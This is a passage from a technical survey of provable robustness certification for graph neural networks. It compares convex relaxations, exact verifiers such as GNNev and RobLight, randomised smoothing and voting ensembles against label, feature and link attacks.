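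A collective version of the certificate adds one binary variable per test node and finds the single set of flipped labels that changes the most predictions. It suits label attacks particularly well because a network is usually trained once and then used for every prediction. On the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with 20 labelled papers and four flipped labels, certifying each node separately could not guarantee any prediction of any graph network, while the collective certificate guaranteed that more than 40% of predictions would stay unchanged for each network in the comparison.

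### What the choice of network changes

The method is exact for infinitely wide networks, so differences between architectures can't come from looser bounds for some of them. The table gives the share of predictions that stay unchanged under the worst shared attack when the attacker flips 5% or 10% of the labels. The Cora-ML and Citeseer graphs contain only their two largest classes.

| Network | Cora-ML, 5% | Cora-ML, 10% | Citeseer, 5% | Citeseer, 10% | Synthetic graph, 5% | Synthetic graph, 10% |
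|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86% | 56% | 66% | 50% | 86% | 67% |
| GCN without ReLU (SGC) | 89% | 63% | 69% | 50% | 94% | 89% |
| GCN with skip connections (Skip-PC) | 84% | 58% | 81% | 59% | 91% | 82% |
| Network that ignores links | 66% | 44% | 65% | 43% | 76% | 51% |

No architecture was best everywhere. Networks without the ReLU ranked at least as high overall as those with it on each dataset, but many of the differences on Cora-ML and Citeseer are smaller than the variation between random choices of labelled papers, which was often 5 to 10 points. The clearest result is that using the links helps when the attacker flips few labels. Relying more on the graph made the networks less robust when the attacker flipped many. Adding depth to networks with skip connections had little effect or made them worse.

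Sabanayagam and colleagues also found that robustness often stops falling for a while as the attack grows. On Cora-ML, raising the share of flipped labels from 5% to 10% lowered SGC's robustness by 25.6 points, but going from 20% to 25% lowered it by only 0.8. They leave the cause open, but the attacker may by then have pushed nearly every prediction into one class. Papers in the dataset that were already predicted to be in that class would keep their prediction, and changing those would mean reversing the classifier, which takes many more flips.

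### Poisoned features and larger datasets

An attacker who edits training features is harder to handle because the kernel changes too. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) computes lower and upper bounds on each kernel entry and uses them in a similar mixed-integer program. The method also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker edits both the training data and the node to be classified. The bounds treat kernel entries as if they could vary independently, so the certificate is sound but incomplete. In comparisons with actual attacks, it was tight for small feature changes and looser for large ones. It could still certify predictions when the attacker could slightly change the features of every labelled node.

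These programs don't scale well. The number of yes-or-no variables grows with the number of labelled nodes, and according to Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, the label certificate is practical only up to a few hundred training points. They found a shortcut for strongly regularised networks. If $C$ is small enough, specifically if

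$$\max_i \sum_j |K_{ij}| \le \frac{1}{C},$$

every $\alpha_i$ equals $C$ whatever the labels are. The prediction is then a weighted vote of the training labels, and with two classes the best attack simply flips the most influential ones first. Suppose four labelled points contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1 to a score of 1.1. Flipping the first label lowers the score by twice its contribution, to 0.1, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −0.7. The prediction is robust to one flip but not to two.

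With this shortcut, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some predictions on the image dataset CIFAR-10 against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. An earlier defence, based on votes among separately trained networks, certified no predictions against more than 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a simple network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and no nonlinear activation. Its inputs were image features that another network had learned without labels.

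The guarantees hold only approximately for real networks, which have finite width. The difference between a network of width $w$ and its kernel version is, with high probability, at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$. The factor $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$ is about 0.6 for the 32 hidden units of Zügner and Günnemann's GCNs and about 0.01 for a million units. A small positive score in the kernel version therefore proves little about a GCN with 32 hidden units.

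## How tight are the convex bounds, and what do other verifiers offer instead?

In the two-node graph with one flip allowed at each node, the true worst margin is 1.5, but the linear program's exact minimum is 0.5, so a better solver can't tighten the bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a limit of this kind applies to every method that relaxes each ReLU separately.

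### The convex relaxation barrier

Between given limits $R$ and $S$, the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the bent line of the ReLU. So a method that encloses each ReLU separately can't give a tighter bound than computing the tightest limits the relaxation allows, putting a triangle around every unstable unit, and solving the linear program exactly. Salman and colleagues call this bound the convex relaxation barrier. Wong and Kolter's dual never exceeds it, and the same reasoning applies to the dual for GCNs.

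Salman and colleagues proved that taking the dual of the original problem, with the bent lines left as they are, gives the same bound as replacing them with triangles, so it does not avoid the barrier. Once the dual variables are fixed, we minimise a linear function of $z$ and $h$ over the bent line at each unit. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it, which here is the triangle.

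To see how much the barrier costs, they computed it for classifiers of handwritten digits, which took more than 22 years of processor time. They compared it with Wong and Kolter's fast dual and with an exact verifier that had an hour per image. Where the exact verifier ran out of time, the true share is only known to lie within a range:

| Training | Hidden layers | ε | Images misclassified or vulnerable | Not certified by the best linear program | Not certified by the fast dual |
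|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 of 100 units | 0.02 | 10–13% | 26% | 35% |
| Ordinary | 2 of 100 units | 0.03 | 20–49% | 66% | 76% |
| Adversarial | 1 of 500 units | 0.1 | 14–31% | 60% | 68% |
| Certified | 2 of 100 units | 0.1 | 14% | 17% | 18% |

For the ordinary network at ε = 0.02, the best linear program certifies 9% more of the images than the fast dual, but still misses at least 13%. The adversarially trained network has only one hidden layer, like most of the GCNs in this field, and its gap is at least 29 points. Certified training reduces the gap to about 3 points, a much larger reduction than a better solver achieves.

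The gap also depends on the budget. Increasing ε from 0.02 to 0.03 on the same network raises the uncertified share from 26% to 66%, partly because more images are vulnerable and partly because the bounds get looser. A bigger budget makes more units unstable, and doubling both limits of a unit doubles the height of its triangle.

The limits widen with depth. Liu and colleagues, whose exact verifier GNNev uses interval limits to narrow its search, measured the average gap between the upper and lower limits in each layer of a three-layer network on Cora. With one deleted link and averaging over neighbours, the gap was 0.42 in the first layer, 4.17 in the second and 41.6 in the third. Some of this growth is real, since a change to an early layer can have larger effects later on, but the measurements don't separate it from growth caused by looseness in the limits.

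### How much stays undecided on graphs

The picture is better for GCNs with one hidden layer under word changes. Chen and colleagues found an error in the published code for the 2019 method that weakened its attacks. It left the certificates unchanged, but some nodes counted as undecided although the corrected attack refutes them. Averaged over global budgets up to 50, correcting it lowered the undecided share from about 7% to 4% on Citeseer, from 12% to 9% on Cora and from 19% to 12% on PubMed. (The same table swaps the sizes of Citeseer and Cora, so the first two results may be swapped as well.)

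The convex relaxation therefore caused less of the original uncertainty than it seemed to. But these averages make the method look better than it does at medium budgets, where a larger share of nodes is undecided. The averages include large budgets, where hardly any node has a certificate but attacks succeed on most nodes, so few are undecided.

### Looking past a single ReLU

The triangle bounds a unit's output using only its total input $z$, regardless of which flips produced that input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets tighter bounds than the triangle allows by relaxing a unit together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so that its inequalities bound the output in terms of the previous layer's values.

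The same idea closes the gap in the two-node graph. Let $r$ be the number of nodes that lose feature 1 and $a$ the number that gain feature 3. The input to unit 2 is then $z_2 = -2 + r + 2a$, and the triangle gives

$$h_2 \le \frac{z_2}{2} + 1 = \frac{r}{2} + a .$$

But the attacker has only two flips, so $r + a \le 2$ and

$$z_2 = a + (r + a - 2) \le a .$$

Since $a$ is never negative, the ReLU's output can't exceed $a$ either. Removals of feature 1 no longer raise the limit on $h_2$. With $z_1 = 5 - 2r - a$, the margin is at least

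$$(5 - 2r - a) - a + 0.5 = 5.5 - 2(r + a) \ge 1.5,$$

which is the true worst case. (Removing feature 2 does less damage per flip, so it doesn't change the result.) The inequality is valid for fractional flips too, and one could add it to the linear program as it stands.

A verifier can also use inequalities that involve several units at once, such as $h_1 + h_2 \ge 1.5$ in the opening example of the square. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that these can't settle every case either. They can become complete if one adds a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU units to the network, or splits the input set into smaller polytopes and treats each one separately.

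Tighter inequalities also make the problem larger. Problems on graphs are already very large, so *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* rules out some of the tightest known formulations.

### Intervals and polyhedra

Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, replaces a set of possible values with a simpler set that contains it, then passes the simpler set through each operation. Versions for GCNs use intervals or polyhedra, and both are for attackers who flip word features.

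The interval version came first, in the 2020 paper *Abstract Interpretation Based Robustness Certification for Graph Convolutional Networks* by Liu, Peng and colleagues. It ranks word flips to bound the first hidden layer, then uses interval arithmetic for the later layers. A faster variant skips the ranking and multiplies the effect of the single most damaging flip by the budget. Both handle all nodes of the graph together, without extracting neighbourhoods.

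Their margin formula subtracts the rival class's output weights from the predicted class's before the last interval step. This avoids some of the loss of precision and is enough to certify Chen and colleagues' two-node case, where the intervals for the separate class scores overlap.

Interval bounds are faster to compute than the 2019 dual but weaker. On Cora-ML, checking all 2,995 nodes took under a second instead of 24 seconds, but the average largest certified budget fell from 16.8 to 7.3. On PubMed, the time fell from 90 seconds to 6 and the average budget from 9.7 to 5.8.

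The polyhedral version of Chen and colleagues keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each hidden value, written in terms of the original words. Flips that raise one unit and lower another then partly cancel, as they do in the real network. They compared the methods on the same trained GCNs and with the same budgets. These are the shares of nodes certified:

| Method | Cora, $Q=1$ | Cora, $Q=10$ | Cora, $Q=30$ | Citeseer, $Q=10$ | PubMed, $Q=10$ |
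|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 2019 dual | 93.7% | 55.0% | 11.2% | 21.4% | 12.9% |
| Polyhedra | 93.7% | 55.2% | 11.5% | 21.6% | 13.6% |
| Polyhedra with coarser limits | 93.7% | 51.4% | 5.8% | 18.7% | 9.2% |

Polyhedra match or beat the dual everywhere in this table, by at most 0.7 points. The margin is small because the two methods do nearly the same calculation on a GCN with one hidden layer. Both use the triangle's upper line, and the polyhedral lower line corresponds to setting $\Omega$ to 0 or 1 in the dual. Zügner and Günnemann instead set $\Omega$ to the slope of the upper line. Both results are therefore lower bounds on the optimum of the same linear program.

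Neither choice of slope is always better. For the single node with margin $2h_1 - h_2 + 0.75$, the default $\Omega = 1/2$ and the polyhedral choice of 1 both fail, but $\Omega = 1/4$ certifies the node. On real graphs the two methods certify slightly different sets of nodes, and since both are sound, one can run both and keep every certificate. The limits on the hidden units matter more than the slopes. In the last row of the table, coarser limits halve the share of nodes certified on Cora at $Q = 30$.

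Chen and colleagues also found their verifier faster than the dual. From Citeseer to PubMed, the dual's running time rose more than sixfold and theirs about threefold. They attribute this to their parallel implementation on a graphics card, so a dual rewritten the same way might be as fast. In certified training, the dual gave more robust networks than polyhedra in 3 of 12 comparisons, and the other 9 showed no clear difference.

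### Polynomials for uncertain links

When links can change, the convex methods lose information at every product of two uncertain quantities. Ladner and colleagues avoid much of this loss with polynomial zonotopes, which describe a set by polynomials in a few shared variables that each lie between −1 and 1. The shared variables let the method track quantities that rise and fall together.

The one-link problem from the edge certificate shows the benefit. There the margin is $a(h-4) + 0.75$ with $h = 8a$ and $a$ between 0 and 1/2. Write $a = \frac14(1+\epsilon)$ and $h = 2(1+\epsilon)$, with $\epsilon$ between −1 and 1. Then

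$$a(h-4) + 0.75 = \tfrac12(1+\epsilon)^2 - (1+\epsilon) + 0.75 = 0.25 + \tfrac12\epsilon^2 .$$

The margin is at least 0.25, so the node is robust. The linear program had returned −0.25 and needed a split to reach the same answer.

A ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the method still has to approximate it and add an error term, and it remains incomplete. But it handles uncertain features and links together, over several rounds of averaging, and works with activation functions other than the ReLU. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of uncertain links and features. In tests on three datasets, the method soon became faster than checking every possible graph.

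### Exact verifiers

An exact verifier can start from the same triangle and add a switch. For an unstable unit, let $\sigma$ be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and require

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le S\sigma, \qquad h \le z - R(1-\sigma).$$

With $\sigma = 1$ these inequalities force $h = z$, and with $\sigma = 0$ they force $h = 0$. If $\sigma$ could take any value between 0 and 1, they would describe the triangle again. The barrier disappears because the solver has to determine whether each unit is on or off, but this search can take exponential time.

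The same approach works for links. A binary variable indicates whether a link is present, and McCormick's four inequalities describe its product with a hidden value exactly, because their upper and lower bounds on the product coincide when the variable is 0 or 1.

*Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* builds its verifier, SCIP-MPNN, on this encoding, for networks that sum over neighbours. Its main contribution is tighter limits. A lower limit that ignores the budget must hold even if the attacker keeps or adds every harmful link and drops every helpful one. SCIP-MPNN starts from the actual neighbours and allows only as many changes as the local budget permits. In one small example, this raises a lower limit from −9 to −4. SCIP-MPNN can also recompute the limits during the search, once the solver has fixed some of the links. The tighter limits let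 it solve 266 more graph classification problems, and it solved node classification problems from earlier work in a fraction of a second.

GNNev, which also handles mean and max aggregation, first gives the solver only the last layer, with interval bounds in place of the earlier layers. If no allowed values change the label, the node is robust and the verifier can stop. Otherwise, it adds the previous layer and tries again. Stopping early saves work because each added layer brings in another ring of neighbours. With a global budget of two link deletions and no additions, GNNev solved every Cora task within 40 seconds.

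GNNev gives exact answers, and they can be discouraging. On MUTAG, a single deletion is enough to change the label of 182 of the 188 molecules for a network that sums over neighbours. In a test on Amazon reviewers, an attacker who could change only the username length, to anything from 1 to 10, could change the prediction for 29% of nodes in a network that averages over neighbours.

RobLight, the verifier from *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, does without a general-purpose solver. It marks every link the attacker could change as unknown and then repeats a short routine:

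1. Set all unknown links as they are in the original graph and run the network. If the label has changed, this graph is an attack.
2. Otherwise, compute interval limits on the class scores over all possible settings of the unknown links. If they rule out a change of label, this branch is safe.
3. If neither step settles the matter, pick an unknown link, preferably one close to the target, and try it both present and absent.

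When a link changes, RobLight recomputes only the values that depend on it. On four-layer networks for Cora, with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions and a time limit of 300 seconds, it did much better than GNNev:

| Combination of neighbours | Solved by RobLight | Average time | Solved by GNNev | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 99.9% | 0.2 s | 75% | 23 s |
| Maximum | 99.8% | 0.4 s | 65% | 94 s |
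| Average | 100% | 0.1 s | 69% | 24 s |

The times cover only solved tasks, so they understate GNNev's difficulties. RobLight outperforms GNNev even though its intervals are loose. Each decision about a link narrows the intervals, and they only have to be tight enough to close a branch. Using the budget to tighten them further didn't make RobLight faster overall.

RobLight can also find exactly how many deletions a prediction withstands. For the network that sums over neighbours, 53% of Cora's papers keep their label whatever the attacker deletes, while 21% can lose it after one deletion. RobLight ran out of time on only 17 of the 2,708 papers. This version of Cora has directed links, and each paper has two incoming links on average, so the attacker often has few to delete.

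The search is still exponential. At the average rate in one Cora experiment, 20 changeable links would require about 70 calls of the routine, compared with two million for a full search. RobLight covers only changes to links. Word changes would be much harder to search, since a neighbourhood of 30 papers has tens of thousands of entries to decide. The GNNev paper concedes that RobLight is faster, but points out that, unlike methods based on mixed-integer solvers, it can't produce a proof that a separate program could check.

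This matters because solvers and their interfaces have bugs. According to the RobLight paper, the version of SCIP-MPNN that runs on the commercial solver Gurobi can report that no attack exists when there is one, which would be a false certificate.

Added links remain hard for all of these tools. GNNev's experiments on node classification allowed only one randomly chosen new link into each node. The results are exact for those links but don't cover the millions of others. None of the three verifiers handles changes to links in a GCN with its usual normalisation.

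### Changing the model instead

Randomised smoothing and voting give up on certifying the original network. They build a new classifier around it whose robustness is easier to prove.

Randomised smoothing creates a new classifier that takes the majority vote over randomly edited copies of the graph. For example, the edits might delete each existing entry with probability 0.9 and add none, and the predicted class might get 95% of the votes.

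If an attacker inserts $k$ entries, the random deletions remove all of them in a fraction $0.9^k$ of the copies, so the attack has no effect on those copies. The predicted class therefore keeps at least $0.95 \times 0.9^k$ of the votes, which is more than half for up to six insertions.

If the attacker deletes $k$ entries instead, a share $0.9^k$ of the original copies already lack those entries. These copies look exactly like copies of the attacked graph. Even if they cast all the dissenting votes, at most $0.05/0.9^k$ of them would dissent, which is less than half for up to 21 deletions.

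Unequal edit costs are easy to include because one can compute a guarantee for every mix of insertions and deletions. In this example, the certificate holds up to a total cost of 6 if insertions and deletions each cost 1, and up to 21 if insertions cost 4.

Sparsity-aware smoothing, which Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann introduced in 2020, uses separate probabilities for adding and deleting entries. This is necessary because real graphs have few links. On Cora-ML, which has 2,995 papers, adding each missing link with 1% probability would add about 45,000 links to the existing 8,416. Words and links can also have their own probabilities, so a single certificate can cover an attacker who changes both.

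The guarantee is probabilistic because the vote shares come from a sample. At 99% confidence per node, up to 20 of 2,000 certificates could be wrong on average, unless one corrects for the number of nodes. The method treats the network as a black box, so it works for any architecture, but the network has to classify nodes well in heavily edited graphs.

Voting over a divided graph, as in *AGNNCert*, needs no sampling, because a fixed rule assigns the links to parts. Suppose there are 60 parts, the predicted class wins by 45 votes to 15, and each changed link affects only one part. Then 14 changes can move at most 14 votes, which leaves the predicted class ahead by 31 to 29. This holds whatever the network does with the changed parts, so the proof needs no bounds on hidden units. *GNNev* groups such ensembles with smoothing as probabilistic, but the vote is deterministic once the division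 is fixed. *PGNNCert*, also from 2025, extends the idea to poisoned training data by training a separate classifier on each part.

If the fixed rule depends on the nodes' identifiers, renumbering the graph can put links into different parts and change the vote. The model then isn't equivariant, so its guarantee doesn't automatically extend to graph edit distance.

### Why the percentages don't line up

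These certified shares can't be ranked directly against one another, because even small differences in what counts as robust can change them a lot. SCIP-MPNN checks the predicted class against only one rival class. On Cora, RobLight found 84% of its tasks robust under that rule, but only 63% when it checked every rival.

Comparisons with smoothing and voting are even harder because their certificates apply to a different model. A smoothed GCN may have low certified accuracy only because the GCN classifies poorly when most links are missing, and high certified accuracy for a voting ensemble doesn't guarantee the robustness of a single GCN trained on the whole graph. The budgets also differ, since ten edits may mean ten words, ten undirected links or ten directed links, and a guarantee against deletions is much easier to give than one against insertions.

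Chen and colleagues' comparison of intervals, polyhedra and the dual is fair because it uses the same weights and attacker for all three. Smoothing and voting change the model, so the weights can't be held fixed. Complete systems can still be compared on the same dataset and against the same attacker by counting the predictions that are both correct and certified. This count reflects the accuracy lost by changing the model.

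| Model | Attacker | Suitable method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Flips words | The 2019 dual, or the polyhedra of Chen and colleagues | Sound, leaves some nodes undecided |
| GCN, when speed matters most | Flips words | Intervals | Sound, weak beyond small budgets |
| GCN | Deletes links | Branch and bound from 2020 | Sound, leaves some nodes undecided |
| GCN | Changes features within ranges and links together | Polynomial zonotopes of Ladner and colleagues | Sound, leaves some cases undecided |
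| Personalised PageRank network | Adds and deletes links | Policy iteration | Exact under local budgets |
| Graph classifier with one graph convolution | Adds and deletes links | Dual or convex envelope of Jin and colleagues | Sound, leaves some graphs undecided |
| Network with sum, average or maximum | Changes a moderate number of listed links | RobLight | Exact if it finishes in time |
| Network with sum, average or maximum | Changes attributes within ranges, or listed links | GNNev, from Liu and colleagues | Exact if it finishes in time |
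| Any network, after smoothing | Adds and deletes words and links at different costs | Sparsity-aware smoothing | Holds with high probability |
| Ensemble over parts of a graph | Changes features, links and nodes arbitrarily | *AGNNCert*, or *PGNNCert* for poisoned training data | Deterministic |
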